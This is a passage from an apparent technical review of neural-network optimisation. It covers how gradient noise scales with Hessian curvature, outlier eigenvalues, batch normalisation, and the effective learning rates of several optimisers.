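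Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation holds only while the loss is well above its final level. Their main theorems also let the number of steep directions grow in proportion to the number of weights. Real image classifiers have perhaps ten outliers among hundreds of thousands of eigenvalues, so the formula for a single direction probably applies to them better than the exact boundaries between the regimes do.

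### How gradient noise grows with curvature

How concentrated the gradient becomes depends on how much noise each direction receives. Many analyses, including the 2017 model of SGD by Jastrzębski and colleagues, assume that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. The usual justification is that, for cross-entropy loss near a minimum, both matrices approximate the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions depend on the weights.

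*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) shows why the noise covariance is not proportional to the Hessian. The Hessian equals the Fisher matrix if the network's probabilities match those of the data. Training labels are fixed, so a match requires a probability of exactly 1 for every correct label. A softmax classifier reaches that only with infinitely large weights, and then all its gradients are zero. A simpler objection is that multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the Hessian by ten but the noise covariance by a hundred, so no fixed constant can relate the two.

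They argue instead that the noise covariance depends on the average of the squared Hessians of single examples, while H is the plain average of those Hessians. Two simple cases show what this implies. Suppose that every example has the same curvature along a given direction. Doubling that curvature then doubles the Hessian entry and quadruples the noise variance. Suppose instead that each example has either no curvature there or a fixed amount, and that steeper directions are those to which more examples contribute. Doubling the number of contributing examples then doubles both quantities. Real networks should lie between these cases, with

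noise variance ∝ curvature^γ, where 1 ≤ γ ≤ 2

The measured exponents fit this range. Along the 1,000 steepest directions of single fully connected layers, γ was close to 1 for squared loss and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. At 1.4, a direction with ten times the curvature has 25 times the noise variance. The exponent differed between layers, and Zhang and colleagues found that a whole network need not follow a single power law.

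The scaling helps to explain the ResNet-32 measurements. Deng and colleagues find that, on a quadratic with a small learning rate, each direction's long-run share of the gradient's squared length is proportional to λᵢσᵢ², where σᵢ² is the noise variance in that direction. If the noise were equal in all directions, the ten outliers with eigenvalue 100 in the invented example would account for only about half of the squared length, the same as their share of the L1 energy. If the noise variance is proportional to λᵢ, they account for more than 99.99 per cent. Noise that grows with curvature can therefore concentrate the gradient in the outlier directions even when flat directions matter as much to the loss as steep ones. This explanation remains an inference because it applies results for fully connected layers to a convolutional network.

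Ghorbani and colleagues derived the concentration from a model in which each mini-batch shifts the minimum at random. If the shifts are equally large in all directions, the gradient noise has γ = 2. That is the upper end of the range and well above the measured exponents, so their model probably exaggerates the effect.

### Separating the possible causes

The comparisons of ResNet-32 with and without batch normalisation show that distant outliers, concentrated gradients and slow training occur together, but not which causes which, because batch normalisation changes the outliers, the gradients and the usable learning rates at once. The test with full-data statistics has a similar weakness, since it needed a learning rate 100 times smaller. The projection and noise experiments are stronger evidence because they alter a network's updates without changing its architecture, though most of those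 networks were small.

**Gradient direction.** Of the proposed causes, the gradient's poor direction has the least support. Turning the noise on and off moved the gradient almost entirely into or out of the outlier directions, yet the loss fell at much the same pace. This makes sense on a quadratic loss, where the step along a flat direction is ηλᵢdᵢ, however large the gradient is in other directions. The flat directions do hold only a tiny share of the gradient, as Ghorbani and colleagues say, but at a fixed learning rate this does not shorten the step along them. The steep part of the gradient does harm if its noise or instability forces the learning rate down, which is a return to their first claim. Song and colleagues used learning rates small enough for the noise to do little harm, so it could matter more at the rates common in practice.

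A smaller top Hessian eigenvalue does not by itself fully explain why batch normalisation speeds up training. In full-batch experiments by Cohen and colleagues, batch normalisation sped up training at a given learning rate without lowering that eigenvalue.

The gap between the outliers and the bulk of the spectrum explains more, because it determines how far the largest safe step falls below the step that suits the flat directions. *BSFA* (2025) provides the most direct support. It uses separate learning rates for the bulk and outlier parts of each update, and found that changing the bulk rate markedly affected training speed, while changing the outlier rate mostly affected stability.

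Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared optimisers. They calculated the learning rate that each optimiser effectively applied to the gradient inside and outside the top subspace. These are the averages over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training for the transformer:

| Optimiser | Nominal rate | Effective rate, top subspace | Effective rate, other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
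| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Optimisers with a higher effective learning rate outside the top subspace trained faster, while the rate inside it did not predict speed. Momentum raises the effective rate in flat directions because successive gradients there point in similar directions. This is only a correlation across four optimisers that differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the scaling experiment.

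Neither result shows that batch normalisation speeds up training by moving the outliers. A more direct test would give an unnormalised network a smaller learning rate in its outlier directions and a larger one elsewhere. If the outliers are the main reason it trains more slowly than the normalised network, this change should close most of the gap.

A low learning rate may also cause large outliers. During training, sharpness tends to rise until the learning rate limits it, so a network trained at a low rate can develop larger outliers than the same network trained at a high one. If an unnormalised network needs a low rate for some other reason, such as very high curvature at its starting weights, it will train slowly and end up with large outliers, even if those outliers did not slow its training. Gilmer and colleagues reported that warmup succeeds in networks without batch normalisation,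 which suggests that at least part of the difficulty arises in the first steps of training.
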